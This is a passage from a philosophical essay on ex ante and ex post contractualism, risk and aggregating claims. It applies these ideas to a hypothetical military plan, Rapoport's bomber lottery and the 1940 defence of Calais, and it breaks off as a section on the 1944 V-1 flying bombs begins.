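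Rüger thinks the ex ante view is the one that aggregates. In his example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. You must let him fire either at the ordinary box, which kills the person inside, or at all the heavy boxes, which leaves 25 people with permanent but fairly minor disfigurements. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will tell you to save her. But suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. If death is worth 0, disfigurement 9.5 and full health 10, each hostage has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so the ex ante view recommends letting him kill the person in the ordinary box.

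The number of hostages decides the result. If fewer than twenty people were in the heavy boxes, the same calculation would favor saving the person in the ordinary one, although no one's injury would change. This is a serious problem for a theory that was supposed to justify rescuing Jones however many people were watching. Frick describes it as counting the numbers without aggregating, and a contractualist who already accepts that only prospects matter can accept the result. But the example shows that the ex ante view gives individuals less protection against the interests of a majority than the transmitter room case suggests.

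Scanlon's own early objection concerned a rule allowing doctors to choose a few people at random and perform painful and dangerous experiments on them against their will. Everyone would have only a tiny chance of being chosen and would benefit from better medicine, so perhaps nobody would have reason to object ex ante. Frick replies that a policy with several stages must pass a "decomposition test": each voluntary act must be justifiable to each person at the time someone performs it. When the doctors operate on an unwilling patient, they can no longer justify it by saying that the patient's risk is tiny. The risky vaccine has no such stage, because nobody ever acts against a child while knowing that the vaccine will fail for that child.

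### Building bridges and flying aeroplanes

Elizabeth Ashford and others have argued that ex post contractualism threatens to forbid ordinary activities such as aviation and bridge building. Almost any large building project or transport system will eventually kill somebody, and the victim's complaint will be much stronger than the complaint of anyone who would have had a longer journey without it. Scanlon tried to avoid this result by requiring only a reasonable level of precaution, but Ashford also criticises that reply.

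Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that many principles contractualists offer as alternatives to aggregation are themselves forms of aggregation. Those that really are different, she argues, work only in a few odd cases, and "would rule out all action" if applied to ordinary conduct that puts other people at some risk. A war plan is an extreme test of this claim. If a single expected death were enough to condemn a plan, no commander could order an attack. If the commander may compare the deaths under different plans, we need to know how to do so without simply adding them up.

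One proposal is to count a death in full only when it is certain that somebody will die. Steuwer objects that this makes too much depend on remote possibilities. Suppose a coin toss will harm one of two people and benefit the other. The coin has a very small chance of landing on its edge and harming neither, so the harm isn't quite certain, but that can hardly change what we owe them. Similarly, either plan for the hill leaves a minute chance that everyone survives, and it would be strange if this chance stopped a future death from counting in full.

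A better proposal is to discount the complaint of whoever turns out worst off by the probability that anybody is harmed at all. Steuwer tests it with variations on a set of cases by Michael Otsuka. In each, the government must avert a disaster either by causing a man in Florida to lose a leg or by putting forty million Californians at a one-in-forty-million risk of death. The risk can take different forms:

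| | How the risk arises | Chance that anyone dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | A giant roulette wheel picks exactly one victim | 100% | 1 |
| Guns | A separate random device controls a gun aimed at each person | 63% | 1 |
| Gas | A gas either kills everyone or harms nobody | 1 in 40 million | 1 |

Under this proposal, the worst-off Californian has a full complaint against death in Wheel but only a tiny one in Gas. If the three cases are equally bad because each has one expected death, we have to add up forty million tiny complaints in Gas. It is then hard to explain why we may not add up the viewers' complaints against Jones. Steuwer concludes that the ex post contractualist should allow the gas, and so must give up the principle of treating equal statistical losses equally. Zameska reports, however, that some people argue the ex post view should comply with this principle.

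An army could face the same problem. In Plan Concentrated, each soldier's fate is independent of the others', so at least one death is practically certain. Suppose instead that the only danger is a hidden charge with a 30% chance of exploding and killing the whole company. The expected number of deaths is still 30, but there is now a 70% chance that nobody dies. The discounted ex post complaint falls from a full death to 30% of one, although every soldier in the company still runs the same risk.

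### Both views on the hill

The ex ante view favours Plan Spread, because a complaint of 26 percentage points outweighs one of 4. But this method ignores how many more people will die. Suppose Plan Spread gave each of the 1,000 soldiers a 14% risk instead of 4%. The exposed company's complaint against Concentrated would be 16 points (30 minus 14), and the others' complaint against Spread would be 14. The ex ante view would still favour Spread, with 140 expected deaths against 30, and would favour Concentrated only if the risk under Spread passed 15%.

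Nobody should accept that without some other principle to limit it. Frick recognizes the problem and thinks a large enough loss of life can outweigh the strongest individual complaint. Rüger replies that an ex post contractualist could add the same principle whenever their theory led to an unwelcome answer, and that a theory that needs so much supplementing contributes little itself. His criticism seems fair. In the hill case, a leader who chooses Spread on ex ante grounds must also explain why ten extra deaths are acceptable and 110 are not.

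The ex post view favours Plan Concentrated. The strongest complaint against either plan is a death, so the plans tie, and the tie-breaker favours the one with fewer expected deaths. Concentrated could prove deadlier, but the chance of that is too small to count much in favour of Spread.

Suikkanen's own theory counts complaints about both risk and death, and lets one person's complaints add up. If someone plays Russian roulette on you and the gun doesn't fire, you can still complain about the risk. If it fires, you can complain about both the risk and your death. On the hill, a soldier who died in the exposed company could complain of death and a 30% risk, while one who died under Spread could complain of death and a 4% risk. The first soldier's combined complaint is stronger, which favours Spread without appealing to how many soldiers die. However, Suikkanen judges general principles by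 the risks people face while living under them. If an army sent a different company each time, a policy of minimising deaths might give everyone a lower risk, and his theory could then favour Concentrated.

### Random choice and plain ignorance

If the commander picks the exposed company at random, each soldier's risk before the draw is only 3%, so at that point nobody has a complaint against Concentrated. Anyone who cared only about one particular soldier would choose Concentrated for him.

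Ignorance can produce the same 3% risk without any draw, as it did for the headquarters that knew its soldiers only as names on a list. Rüger illustrates the problem by changing the selective vaccine case. Suppose we tested all the children, found 1,000 for whom the vaccine won't work, and then lost the names in a computer failure. Each child now has a 0.1% risk as far as we can tell, so on Frick's view the vaccine becomes permissible. If we chose it and then recovered the names, his view would give us reason to switch to another vaccine that is certain to fail for a different 1,000 children, because we don't yet know who they are. Rüger thinks that would be arbitrary, and it is hard to disagree. It would be just as odd for a commander to choose Concentrated while the radio was down and switch to Spread on learning which company was nearest the hill.

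Steuwer proposes using objective chances, meaning probabilities that belong to the world and not just to our information about it. "The company nearest the hill" already refers to particular soldiers, and they face a 30% risk whether or not headquarters knows their names. He compares this to the case of a doctor who must give two unconscious patients the same treatment, knowing that they have different diseases but not which patient has which. She knows that the treatment will help one at the other's expense, and she shouldn't use her ignorance to hide this conflict by telling herself that each patient has a 50% chance of either disease and that their interests therefore coincide. But if the draw is truly random and hasn't happened yet, no particular soldiers already face the higher risk, and Steuwer would count each soldier's risk as 3%.

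Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that even equal chances may not give the loser good reason to accept the result. The loser of a coin toss can accept that he might easily have won. That is harder when two fifty-year-olds need the same indivisible good and it goes to whoever had the lower number in a lottery for university places decades earlier. Their chances were equal when the numbers were drawn, but with a lower number the loser would have studied in another city, made other friends and become quite a different person. Soldiers could make a similar complaint if a commander chose their company for the exposed position by the number it received when they enlisted. A draw on the morning of the attack would give them a better reason to accept the result.

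Better forecasts also change the ex ante verdict. If a planner could name every soldier who would die, forty under Spread and thirty under Concentrated, the strongest complaint against each plan would be certain death, and the ex ante argument for Spread would disappear. For someone who measures risk by the available information, as Frick does, that argument depends partly on nobody knowing who will be killed. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve have argued that we should decide as we would with full information, and here we already know that full information would probably favour Concentrated. Steuwer can resist this conclusion if the deaths are still objectively open, because then no forecaster could name the victims. A leader who cites ex ante complaints against a superior planner needs to make a similar claim.

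### Identified and statistical lives

Many people would spend more to rescue one trapped miner than to prevent several deaths in future accidents. The miner is an identified victim, while the people better safety would save are statistical victims. In a 2009 article on HIV, Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued that equal respect for lives leaves no moral basis for preferring identified victims. In their view, treating people who already have AIDS shouldn't take priority if prevention would save more lives. Frick's chapter *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS* disputes that inference.

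He compares individual claims. Suppose rescuing a trapped miner, who would otherwise die, costs as much as safety measures that would reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners. The safety measures would save two lives on average. But if we had to choose between the trapped miner and just one of the others, we would obviously save the trapped miner from certain death rather than reduce the other miner's risk by two percentage points. None of the 100 has a stronger claim than that other miner, so if we may not combine their claims, we must rescue the trapped miner. Rüger answers that an ex post contractualist isn't committed to the opposite result, because the chance that at least two miners would die is only about 60%.

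With 1,000 other miners, the safety measures would save twenty lives on average. Frick agrees that his view goes too far if it still requires the rescue, though he doesn't say at what number it becomes unreasonable. The rescue leads to nineteen extra deaths in this version and one in the other. Plan Spread's ten extra deaths fall between the two, so his examples don't settle the hill case. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) thinks ex ante contractualism captures many cases in which saving the most people conflicts with saving those most at risk, but that it may be impossible to square with all our intuitions.

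*Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* describes Karen Jenni and George Loewenstein's proposal that a preference for identified victims may really be a dislike of concentrated risk. In one of the findings behind the proposal, people worried more about a vaccination programme when only 10% of the population was susceptible to its side effects than when everyone was, although about a thousand people would die in either case. An identified victim is the extreme case, a group of one in which everybody will die. If this is right, the exposed company could have a special claim even if nobody knew its members' names or faces. However, the finding concerns how people react, and in that comparison spreading the risk did not increase the number of deaths.

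H. Orri Stefánsson offers a moral version of the same idea, in which each point of survival chance matters more when the person's chance is low. Żuradzki (2026), in *Future-oriented chance prioritarianism*, develops this view without endorsing it. On this view, raising Bob's chance of survival from 40% to 50% would do more good than raising Ann's from 80% to 90%.

In the hill case, moving from Concentrated to Spread removes 26 expected deaths from the exposed company and adds 36 elsewhere. Spread is therefore better only if a point of risk to an exposed soldier counts at least about 38% more than a point to anyone else. If we measure the value of a chance by its square root, it counts only about 9% more, which is why the mild dislike of inequality in the opening example did not favour Spread.

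Żuradzki also shows that it can be unclear who is worst off, because the answer can depend on whether we look at everyone at risk of a disease or only at those who catch it. In his example, a million people aged 55 to 64 have a 33.4% chance of catching a virus, which kills 0.75% of those infected. A million people aged 65 to 74 have a 10% chance of catching it, but it kills 2.5% of those infected. The younger group has a slightly higher overall risk of death (0.2505% against 0.25%), yet an infected person in the older group is more than three times as likely to die as one in the younger group.

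This matters for any plan that seems to share risk equally. Suppose the 4% risk under Plan Spread is an average, and a more detailed forecast shows that the 100 soldiers leading the advance would face a 31% risk and the other 900 a 1% risk, which still makes 40 expected deaths. If those 100 came from companies other than the exposed one, their complaint against Spread would be 31 points, while the exposed company's complaint against Concentrated would be 29 (30 minus 1). The ex ante view would then favour Concentrated. A leader should therefore ask for equally detailed forecasts of the alternative before rejecting the casualty-minimising plan because its risk is concentrated.

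### When small claims may add up

Limited aggregation is an attempt to rescue Jones without ignoring large numbers of serious claims. In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Voorhoeve proposes adding up only the claims that are strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Many lost legs could outweigh one death, but no number of headaches could. He reasons partly that a person may reasonably give her own interests extra weight, up to a point. Someone about to lose a leg might be justified in saving it rather than a stranger's life, but someone with a headache could not decently ask for such priority.

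If only outcomes count, every claim on the hill concerns a death, so all of them are relevant and Plan Concentrated wins, with 30 deaths to Spread's 40. If risks count, the verdict depends on whether a 4-point complaint is strong enough to compete with a 26-point one, when it is only about 15% as strong. If the threshold is lower than that, we add up all the complaints and Concentrated wins. If it is higher, the 900 small complaints don't count and Spread wins. It is far from obvious where the threshold should be, and we can't work it out from the example.

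Oddly, the threshold also makes the ten extra deaths under Plan Spread easier to justify just because the danger is spread over more people. Suppose that in an army of 10,000, Spread gives everyone a 0.4% risk of death and Plan Concentrated again gives 100 soldiers a 30% risk. The expected deaths are still 40 under Spread and 30 under Concentrated. But a complaint against Spread is now only a little over 1% as strong as a complaint against Concentrated, so many more people would say that it doesn't count.

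One could avoid this by treating every risk of death as relevant to every other, however small, because death is at stake in each case. Steuwer thinks this gives tiny risks too much importance. Suppose we can save either of two people, but saving one requires an ambulance trip that puts somebody else at a minute risk of death. If that risk always counted, it would break the tie, and we would have to save the person who didn't need the ambulance. Steuwer finds this implausible and prefers to compare the discounted strength of the complaints, which leaves the threshold problem unsolved.

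Seth Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* (2018) is about small risks that people run again and again. Most of us would save a life rather than prevent any number of headaches, but would prevent enough headaches rather than remove a sufficiently small risk of death. If we make that second choice often enough, somebody will almost certainly die, but we don't usually think we must stop making it. Lazar argues that a limited aggregation view can accommodate all these judgements.

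Joe Horton disagrees, arguing in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020) that risk makes every limited view untenable and that we should aggregate fully. Suppose that, for each of a billion people, preventing a headache is better than removing a one-in-a-billion risk of death. If we made that choice for everyone, with the risks arranged so that exactly one person would die, each person would have the better prospect. But we would have let one person die to prevent a billion headaches, which limited aggregation was meant to forbid.

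Patrick Tomlin's objection in *On Limited Aggregation* (2017) applies to risk but doesn't depend on it. If a claim counts only when it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side, two equally strong claims can be treated differently. Suppose a force of twelve companies, each with 100 soldiers, has two possible plans, and a complaint counts only if it is at least a fifth as strong as the strongest opposing one.

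| | Strongest complaints | Smaller complaints | Do the smaller complaints count? | Total that counts, in expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the first plan | 100 soldiers, 30 points each | 200 soldiers, 4 points each | Yes, since 4 is more than a fifth of 15 | 38 |
| Against the second plan | 100 soldiers, 15 points each | 800 soldiers, 4 points each | No, since 4 is less than a fifth of 30 | 15 |

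Under this rule, the commander should choose the second plan, even though it has nine more expected deaths (47 rather than 38, counting everyone). That increase might be acceptable as a way to protect the soldiers with the 30-point complaint. But the 800 soldiers could fairly ask why an extra 4% risk of death counts when it falls on somebody else but not when it falls on them.

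## Soldiers sent to near-certain death: the bomber lottery and Calais in 1940

If a commander draws lots for the exposed position, he can tell every soldier beforehand that the plan lowers that soldier's risk. Ex ante contractualists accept this justification, at least until the draw. A story about bomber crews told by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport is a very hard case for it, because anyone who loses the draw is certain to die.

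### One-way flights in the Pacific

The bomber lottery story goes back to Rapoport's *Strategy and Conscience* (1964), and Steven Pinker retold it in *How the Mind Works* (1997). At a bomber base in the Pacific during the Second World War, a flier had a 25% chance of surviving his quota of missions. Somebody calculated that planes carrying twice as many bombs could do the same job in half as many flights, but would have no room for the fuel to get home. If the fliers drew lots, half would fly to certain death and the other half would stay on the ground, so each man's chance of survival would rise from 25% to 50%. Nobody put the scheme into practice. Rapoport believed the story was true but could not verify it.

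Out of every hundred fliers, 75 die on ordinary missions and 50 die under the lottery. On average, the lottery saves 37.5 of the 50 men who win the draw and would otherwise have died, but it also kills 12.5 of the 50 who lose it and would have survived ordinary missions. Nobody can ever find out which men were in either group.

The arithmetic has a flaw. A one-way flight with a double load kills one crew for every two normal loads. Ordinary flights kill more than that only if a crew has more than a 50% chance of dying on each one. A 25% chance of surviving a long quota implies a much lower risk per flight, about 5% if the quota was 25 equally dangerous missions. At that rate, a hundred men would make about 1,390 individual flights before all had died or finished. Replacing those with 695 one-way flights would take almost seven times as many men as the base had. The lottery saves lives only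 if the quota is a single mission. With two missions, the number of deaths is the same either way, and with more, the lottery kills more men.

The figure of 25% resembles one from Europe. According to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *Bigger Raids, Bigger Losses and Crisis*, 25% of Eighth Air Force bomber crewmen completed their 25-mission tours in 1943. More than a quarter survived, however, because the other 75% included men who were captured or severely wounded. Rapoport's story is best treated as a thought experiment about one very dangerous mission.

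### What a draw adds

There are three ways to carry out that mission.

| | Deaths per 100 fliers | Each flier's risk before anyone is chosen | Each flier's risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone flies with fuel to return | 75 | 75% | 75% |
| The commander names 50 men to fly one way | 50 | 100% for the men he has in mind, 0% for the rest | 100% or 0% |
| The fliers draw lots to fly one way | 50 | 50% | 100% or 0% |

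The draw is meant to make the plan with fewer deaths fairer than it would be if the commander chose the men himself. It isn't needed to make the present system fairer, because ordinary missions already treat the fliers equally.

Fifty men die with or without the draw, so anyone who counts only deaths must think it pointless. The economist Peter Diamond rejected this kind of reasoning in 1967, in a comment on John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. Suppose a benefit can go to only one of two people and would do either of them the same amount of good. On Harsanyi's theory, tossing a coin is no better than giving it to the first person. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second person a "fair shake".

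John Broome tried to explain why in *Fairness* (1990). In his view, fairness requires us to satisfy people's claims to a good in proportion to the strength of those claims. If two people have equal claims to something indivisible, we can't satisfy both, but we can give each an equal chance of getting it, which Broome calls "a sort of surrogate satisfaction".

One of Broome's examples is close to the hill case. Somebody must go on a mission that will probably kill her. One candidate would do the job better than the others but is no more likely to survive it. Sending her may be best overall, but Broome thinks she could reasonably call it unfair, because her talent does not weaken her claim to stay behind. The company nearest the hill could make the same complaint, since its position makes it more useful than the others but its soldiers have just as much to lose. Broome does not think fairness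 always outweighs other considerations, so a commander might still be right to send that company.

In *From Choice to Chance?*, Henning doubts there is any duty to hold a lottery, even between two castaways with exactly equal claims. He argues that a chance is not a benefit in itself. Suppose an official has one can of food for several hungry people and gives each of them a can opener before deciding who gets the can. Nobody should refuse the opener, but the losers are no better off than if only the winner had received an opener.

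He makes the same point about a castaway who learns that a rescuer will choose between him and another person, either by tossing a fair coin or by saving the one whose name the rescuer wrote down earlier. If the castaway thinks both names are equally likely to be on the paper, he has no reason to give up anything for the coin toss. A castaway who had lost a toss would gladly trade the 50% chance he once had for a new chance, however small.

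A lottery might instead be valuable because it prevents favouritism. Henning replies that other procedures can do this too, such as saving whoever blinks next. Prejudice may also affect the choice before the toss, if the rescuer fails to see that the two people have equal claims. In a bomber squadron, a commander might declare his friends indispensable and leave their names out of the draw. Henning accepts that public institutions may have to show that they are impartial, but he thinks a quota does this at least as well as a lottery. For an army, a quota would mean sharing the danger between units over time.

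Fumagalli (2021) similarly argues in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources* that lotteries in medicine are justified in fewer cases than their supporters claim.

These objections work well against a duty to toss coins in lifeboats, where the number of deaths is the same either way. They are weaker against the bomber lottery, because the fliers have a reason to agree to it. On Henning's account, if two people with equal claims to a car agree to toss for it, the loser no longer has a claim to use it that afternoon. But castaways have no obvious reason to agree to a toss unless they fear that the rescuer will otherwise wrong them, and in that case Henning thinks they agree under duress. The fliers would agree because the lottery doubles their chance of survival, and the danger they want to avoid comes from the enemy. If the air force may order the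 ordinary missions, the fliers' agreement seems no more suspect than a patient's consent to risky surgery.

This depends on the fliers having similar prospects. Suppose that 20 of the hundred are experienced and have a 65% chance of surviving an ordinary mission, while the other 80 have a 15% chance. The average is still 25%, but the lottery would lower the experienced men's chances to 50%, so they could object before anyone drew lots. A planner that could accurately forecast each crew's chances might therefore prevent an agreement that all of them would have accepted when they knew only the average.

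### What to tell the losers

Spiekermann intends his standard, that the loser could easily have won, for draws that people did not agree to in advance. He thinks meeting it shows respect for the loser as the person he actually is and spares him from learning that he never had any hope of winning.

One of his examples fails this standard even more clearly than the old lottery for university places. An official has to give a good to one of two people. She knows that exactly one of them was conceived on an even date, and she gives it to that person. Each had the same odds as far as anyone knew, but the loser could not have won, because conception on a different date would almost certainly have meant a different sperm and so a different child.

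The American draft lottery for the Vietnam War also used dates, but it comes closer to what Spiekermann wants. In December 1969 officials drew capsules containing the days of the year, and men born on the dates drawn first had to serve first. A man who lost could have escaped with the same birthday if somebody had picked up a different capsule. The officials had not mixed the capsules properly, however, and too many dates late in the year were drawn early. Nobody had planned this, so the officials' motives were impartial. But a man born in December could complain, and Henning admits that the loser of a toss with a secretly biased coin seems to have a similar grievance.

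Frick disagrees with Spiekermann about chances that exist only because of our ignorance. He compares a ticket for a lottery that a random device has yet to draw with a scratch card that already is or isn't a winner. If the odds are the same and someone offers you a little money to swap the lottery ticket for the scratch card, he argues, you have no reason to refuse. Spiekermann replies that the buyer of a losing scratch card could easily have picked another card, but a child whose genes make a vaccine fatal could never have been one of the lucky ones. He also remarks that the people in these examples usually die and so never ask for reasons. Fliers who lose the draw, however, have time to ask before take-off.

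People may care about how a draw is done even when their odds stay the same. *All probabilities are equal, but some probabilities are more equal than others*, by Letsou, Naeh and Segal, begins with Graham Greene's novel *The Tenth Man*, in which thirty French hostages draw slips from a shoe to decide which three the Germans will shoot. The paper then models people who judge a draw stage by stage instead of multiplying the probabilities. If a hundred people take turns to draw and one slip is fatal, everyone has a 1% risk. Yet under certain assumptions about their preferences, the model implies that going first or last is best and going 91st is worst. Under the same assumptions, it is at least as good for all of them if an official draws the victim's name in one step.

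Pinker thought that few people would accept the bomber lottery, and suggested that we can volunteer for a deadly risk only while we don't know when death will come. He may be right about the psychology, but the story isn't evidence of how real fliers would choose. The preferences in the model would not explain a refusal. On a scale from 0 for death to 1 for survival, one of Letsou and colleagues' illustrative functions gives the lottery's 50% chance of survival a value of 0.38, and the alternative's 25% chance a value of 0.17.

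### Once the draw is over

Before the draw, each flier can object to ordinary missions because they carry a 75% risk of death, 25 percentage points more than the lottery, and he has no complaint against the lottery. After the draw, a man who has lost faces certain death. He can object that the 50% risk he accepted is now past, and that the commander is about to send him in particular to be killed. Frick's decomposition test supports his objection, because it requires each voluntary act to be justifiable at the time, and the order to take off is a separate act from the draw.

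The strength of his complaint depends on what he wants the commander to do instead. If he wants everyone to return to ordinary missions, his complaint is 25 points, because his risk of death is 100% instead of 75%. But each of the winners would then go from no risk to a 75% risk, a complaint of 75 points each, so even after the draw the strongest complaint is against abandoning the scheme. If he wants another flier to go in his place, his complaint is 100 points, but so is the other man's. The fliers drew lots to break that tie, and a second draw would only put somebody else in the same position.

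A draw does less to justify Plan Concentrated. Once the commander has drawn a company, each of its soldiers has a complaint of 26 points, while each of the other soldiers has a complaint of only 4 points against switching to Plan Spread. The bomber lottery is still justified after the draw because ordinary missions are so deadly for everyone. A commander can't use it to defend a draw that reduces expected deaths from 40 to 30 in a force of a thousand.

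The loser's earlier agreement should also count for something, because if he had won, he would have stayed on the ground and expected another man to fly. It is less clear that anyone may force him to keep it. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a promise not to defend yourself against force is void, because nobody can give up the right to resist death. In Greene's novel, a lawyer agrees to the draw like the rest, but when he draws a marked slip, he offers everything he owns to anyone who will die in his place, and another prisoner accepts. An air force that adopted the lottery would have to expect some losers to ditch their planes near a friendly ship.

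Drawing lots may also comfort the person giving the order. *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (2021) describes how military firing squads traditionally gave at least one member, chosen at random, a blank cartridge, so that no member could be sure of having killed the prisoner. Henning thinks a rescuer who leaves the choice to a coin gets only false relief, because deciding that a person will die if the coin lands heads is still deciding who dies. That seems right, and it applies equally to a commander who draws lots.

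### A test for everyone or a better test for half

Peter Ubel and colleagues (1996) posed a milder choice of this kind in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis in a Setting of Budget Constraints*, the medical survey behind Bovens's example of the cheap and strong drugs. They asked people to choose a screening test for colon cancer. The budget would pay for either a cheaper test for the whole population, which would save 1,000 lives, or a better test for half of it, which would save 1,100.

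| | Number surveyed | Chose the cheaper test for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Prospective jurors | 568 | 56% |
| Medical ethicists | 74 | 53% |
| Experts in medical decision making | 73 | 41% |

Most of those who chose the cheaper test gave fairness as their reason. Some thought testing only half the population was politically impossible, and others thought a hundred lives was too small a gain. The survey included only 74 ethicists, so 53% is not distinguishable from an even split.

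These answers are hard to explain by comparing individual complaints. In a population of a million, the cheaper test gives each person a 0.1% chance of being saved, and the better test gives each person in the chosen half a 0.22% chance. Someone outside that half loses 0.1 percentage points if the better test is used, while someone inside it loses 0.12 points if the cheaper test is used. So even after the half is chosen, the larger complaint is against the cheaper test. Respondents who chose that test for reasons of fairness seem to have objected to leaving people out altogether.

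A follow-up study by Ubel and colleagues in 2000 supports this reading, because the preference for the less effective test weakened considerably when neither test could reach everyone. On the hill, Plan Concentrated doesn't deny anyone protection that the others receive. It gives a hundred soldiers a worse chance of survival, but 70% of them still survive, so the survey offers only weak support for rejecting the plan.

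People also don't always prefer to spread harm. *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* applies the theory that people give too much weight to small probabilities. On that theory, a 33% chance of harm for each of three people seems worse than a 50% chance for each of two, even though one person is harmed on average in both cases. Plan Spread would seem worse than it is for the same reason.

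### The garrison at Calais

The soldiers at Calais were not chosen by lot. In May 1940 German tanks reached the Channel and cut off the British Expeditionary Force (BEF) and much of the French army. Britain landed a brigade under Brigadier Claude Nicholson at Calais on 22 and 23 May. It included two regular infantry battalions, a battalion of Territorials (part-time volunteers) and a tank regiment. Counting the troops already in the town, Nicholson had about 4,000 British soldiers and several hundred French. The German 10th Panzer Division attacked them.

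The orders kept changing. Before Nicholson landed, BEF headquarters had told the tank regiment to move inland towards Saint-Omer. The BEF's adjutant general then wanted the troops to help Boulogne, and later the War Office in London told Nicholson to escort a convoy of rations to Dunkirk. Early on 24 May, the War Office told him it had decided in principle to evacuate. Britain had just angered the French by evacuating its garrison from Boulogne, about twenty miles down the coast. General Fagalde, the French commander of the Channel ports, forbade a second evacuation, and by that night London had told Nicholson to stay for the sake of Allied solidarity. On the evening of 25 May, Winston Churchill, the war secretary Anthony Eden and the army chief Edmund Ironside confirmed the decision. They told him, "Every hour you continue to exist is of the greatest help to the BEF." The garrison surrendered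 the following afternoon.

About 300 British soldiers died, and around 3,500 went into captivity, where Nicholson died in 1943. Roughly 8% of the defenders were killed, compared with 30% in Plan Concentrated. Calais is remembered as a sacrifice because Churchill knowingly gave up the whole garrison to death or capture, but most of the men came home after five years as prisoners.

Accounts differ on whether the defenders of Calais held up the German advance. Churchill wrote in his war memoirs that the three days gained there allowed the Allies to hold the line of canals west of Dunkirk, and that otherwise the army would have been lost. Lionel Ellis, the British official historian, likewise thought that the defence of Boulogne and Calais diverted German armour long enough for the Allies to close a gap west of Dunkirk. Heinz Guderian, who commanded the German corps, praised the defenders but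 insisted that they had no influence on events outside Dunkirk. He had an interest in blaming Hitler, who halted the tanks near Dunkirk on 24 May and let them move again only on 26 May. Churchill had an interest in justifying the defence of Calais, since he had ordered it.

The dispute is about the whole battle, but the decision on 25 May concerned only its last day. The garrison held out for about twenty hours after that decision, and for most of that time Hitler's order kept the other armoured divisions halted. The earlier fighting may well have gained valuable time, but it is much harder to believe that the final refusal to evacuate did. Churchill, however, could not count on the Germans staying halted.

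He also did not need to expect much from the delay. When the Dunkirk evacuation began, the Admiralty hoped to bring back about 45,000 men. Roughly 3,800 were killed or captured at Calais, so the stand would have reduced expected losses if it raised the chance of rescuing those 45,000 by more than about 8 percentage points. The ships eventually brought back about 338,000, and for that number an increase of a little over one point would have been enough. This assumes that the navy could have safely taken off the entire Calais garrison under fire, which favors the case for evacuation.

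These figures may justify the decision to somebody who adds up losses. But nobody could have told a rifleman at Calais that a fair draw might easily have spared him, because there had been no draw. The Guards at Boulogne, on the same coast, went home, so he had good reason to think that others had been luckier. It was also too late to hold a draw, because only the soldiers in Calais could defend the town. Only the purpose of the stand could still justify the order to him, and a soldier has much more reason to accept an order given to protect the army at Dunkirk than one given to reassure an ally.

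### Whether soldiers have agreed to the risk

Many people would answer that soldiers accept such risks when they join. Hobbes thought this depended on how they came to be in the army. In many cases, a man ordered to fight by the sovereign may refuse without injustice, for example if he provides a capable substitute. But a man who enlists and takes the pay can no longer use fear as an excuse, and may not run away without his captain's permission.

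For volunteers, the reply explains why a commander may put them in danger, but not why he may choose one plan over another. A soldier who has agreed to obey lawful orders has agreed to Plan Spread as much as to Plan Concentrated. If the exposed company complains that the commander has given it a 30% risk when he could have given it 4%, he can't answer that its members enlisted, because they didn't agree to be treated as less important than the other companies.

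Consent to a particular mission is different. In April 1942 eighty American airmen flew sixteen bombers from an aircraft carrier to attack Japan, knowing that the planes could not land on the carrier afterwards. Lieutenant Colonel James Doolittle had asked for volunteers and allowed them to withdraw. They planned to land in China, so this wasn't a suicide mission, but none of the bombers returned and seven of the men died. An airman who knew the odds and could have stayed behind without disgrace has little ground for complaint. But it is hard to refuse when the rest of the crew is going, and commanders can rarely offer the choice. Nicholson, for example, could not have let his men vote on whether to hold Calais.

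Conscripts have not agreed even to the general danger, so a government needs some other justification for sending them, such as the defence of the country that protects them. A draw can make the selection fairer. *Killed in and after Action* (2025) found that the Vietnam draft lottery affected who died in combat. Among men born in 1951, those whose numbers made them eligible for the draft accounted for 60.92% of combat deaths, against the 34.25% expected if the lottery had made no difference. This implies that an eligible man was about three times as likely to die in combat as one who was not. For men born from 1944 to 1949, the difference was not significant, since ordinary conscription had already applied to them before the lottery began.

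The lottery settled only who would be liable to serve. The army then decided where to send each man, and it could still put him in the company nearest the hill. A fair draft therefore does not answer his complaint about a particular plan. Conscription makes that complaint somewhat stronger, because a government that forces people to face danger has more reason to share the danger evenly. But if the other companies are also full of conscripts, they can object to the extra deaths under Plan Spread for the same reason.

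Michael Walzer starts from the officer's duties rather than the soldier's consent. In *Two Kinds of Military Responsibility* (1981), he argues that an officer is responsible to his superiors for winning, but also responsible for the soldiers under him, whose lives are in his care because he is allowed to use them. The officer must keep their risks as low as he can and not waste their lives by continuing battles he can't win or pursuing victories that aren't worth the deaths.

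This duty holds whether the soldiers are volunteers or conscripts, and it gives a clear reason to reject some plans. If Churchill had known that another day at Calais would achieve nothing, the order to fight on would have wasted lives, however willingly the men had enlisted. But the aim was to delay the Germans, so the order was not wrong simply because Nicholson could not win.

Walzer's duty is less helpful when both plans achieve their purpose. The captain of the exposed company is responsible for a hundred soldiers and should press for Plan Spread, which would reduce their expected deaths from 30 to 4. The commander of the whole force is responsible for a thousand, and Plan Spread would raise their expected deaths from 30 to 40. If he rejects Plan Concentrated to protect the exposed company, he has to justify that to the other nine hundred, whose lives are equally in his care.

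## Steering flying bombs towards south London in 1944

In the summer of 1944 the British government had a way to save many Londoners from German flying bombs, but only by moving the danger from some parts of London to others. Unlike soldiers, these residents did not belong to an army that could order them into danger, and their government existed partly to protect them. Military advisers wanted to go ahead with the plan. Ministers did not dispute that it would save lives, but they refused.

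The first V-1 flying bombs, pilotless aircraft loaded with explosives, crossed the Channel on 13 June 1944, a week after D-Day. V-1s killed 6,184 people in Britain, according to Alexander's *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'*. The V-2 rockets that followed in September killed another 2,754.

### How a report could move a bomb

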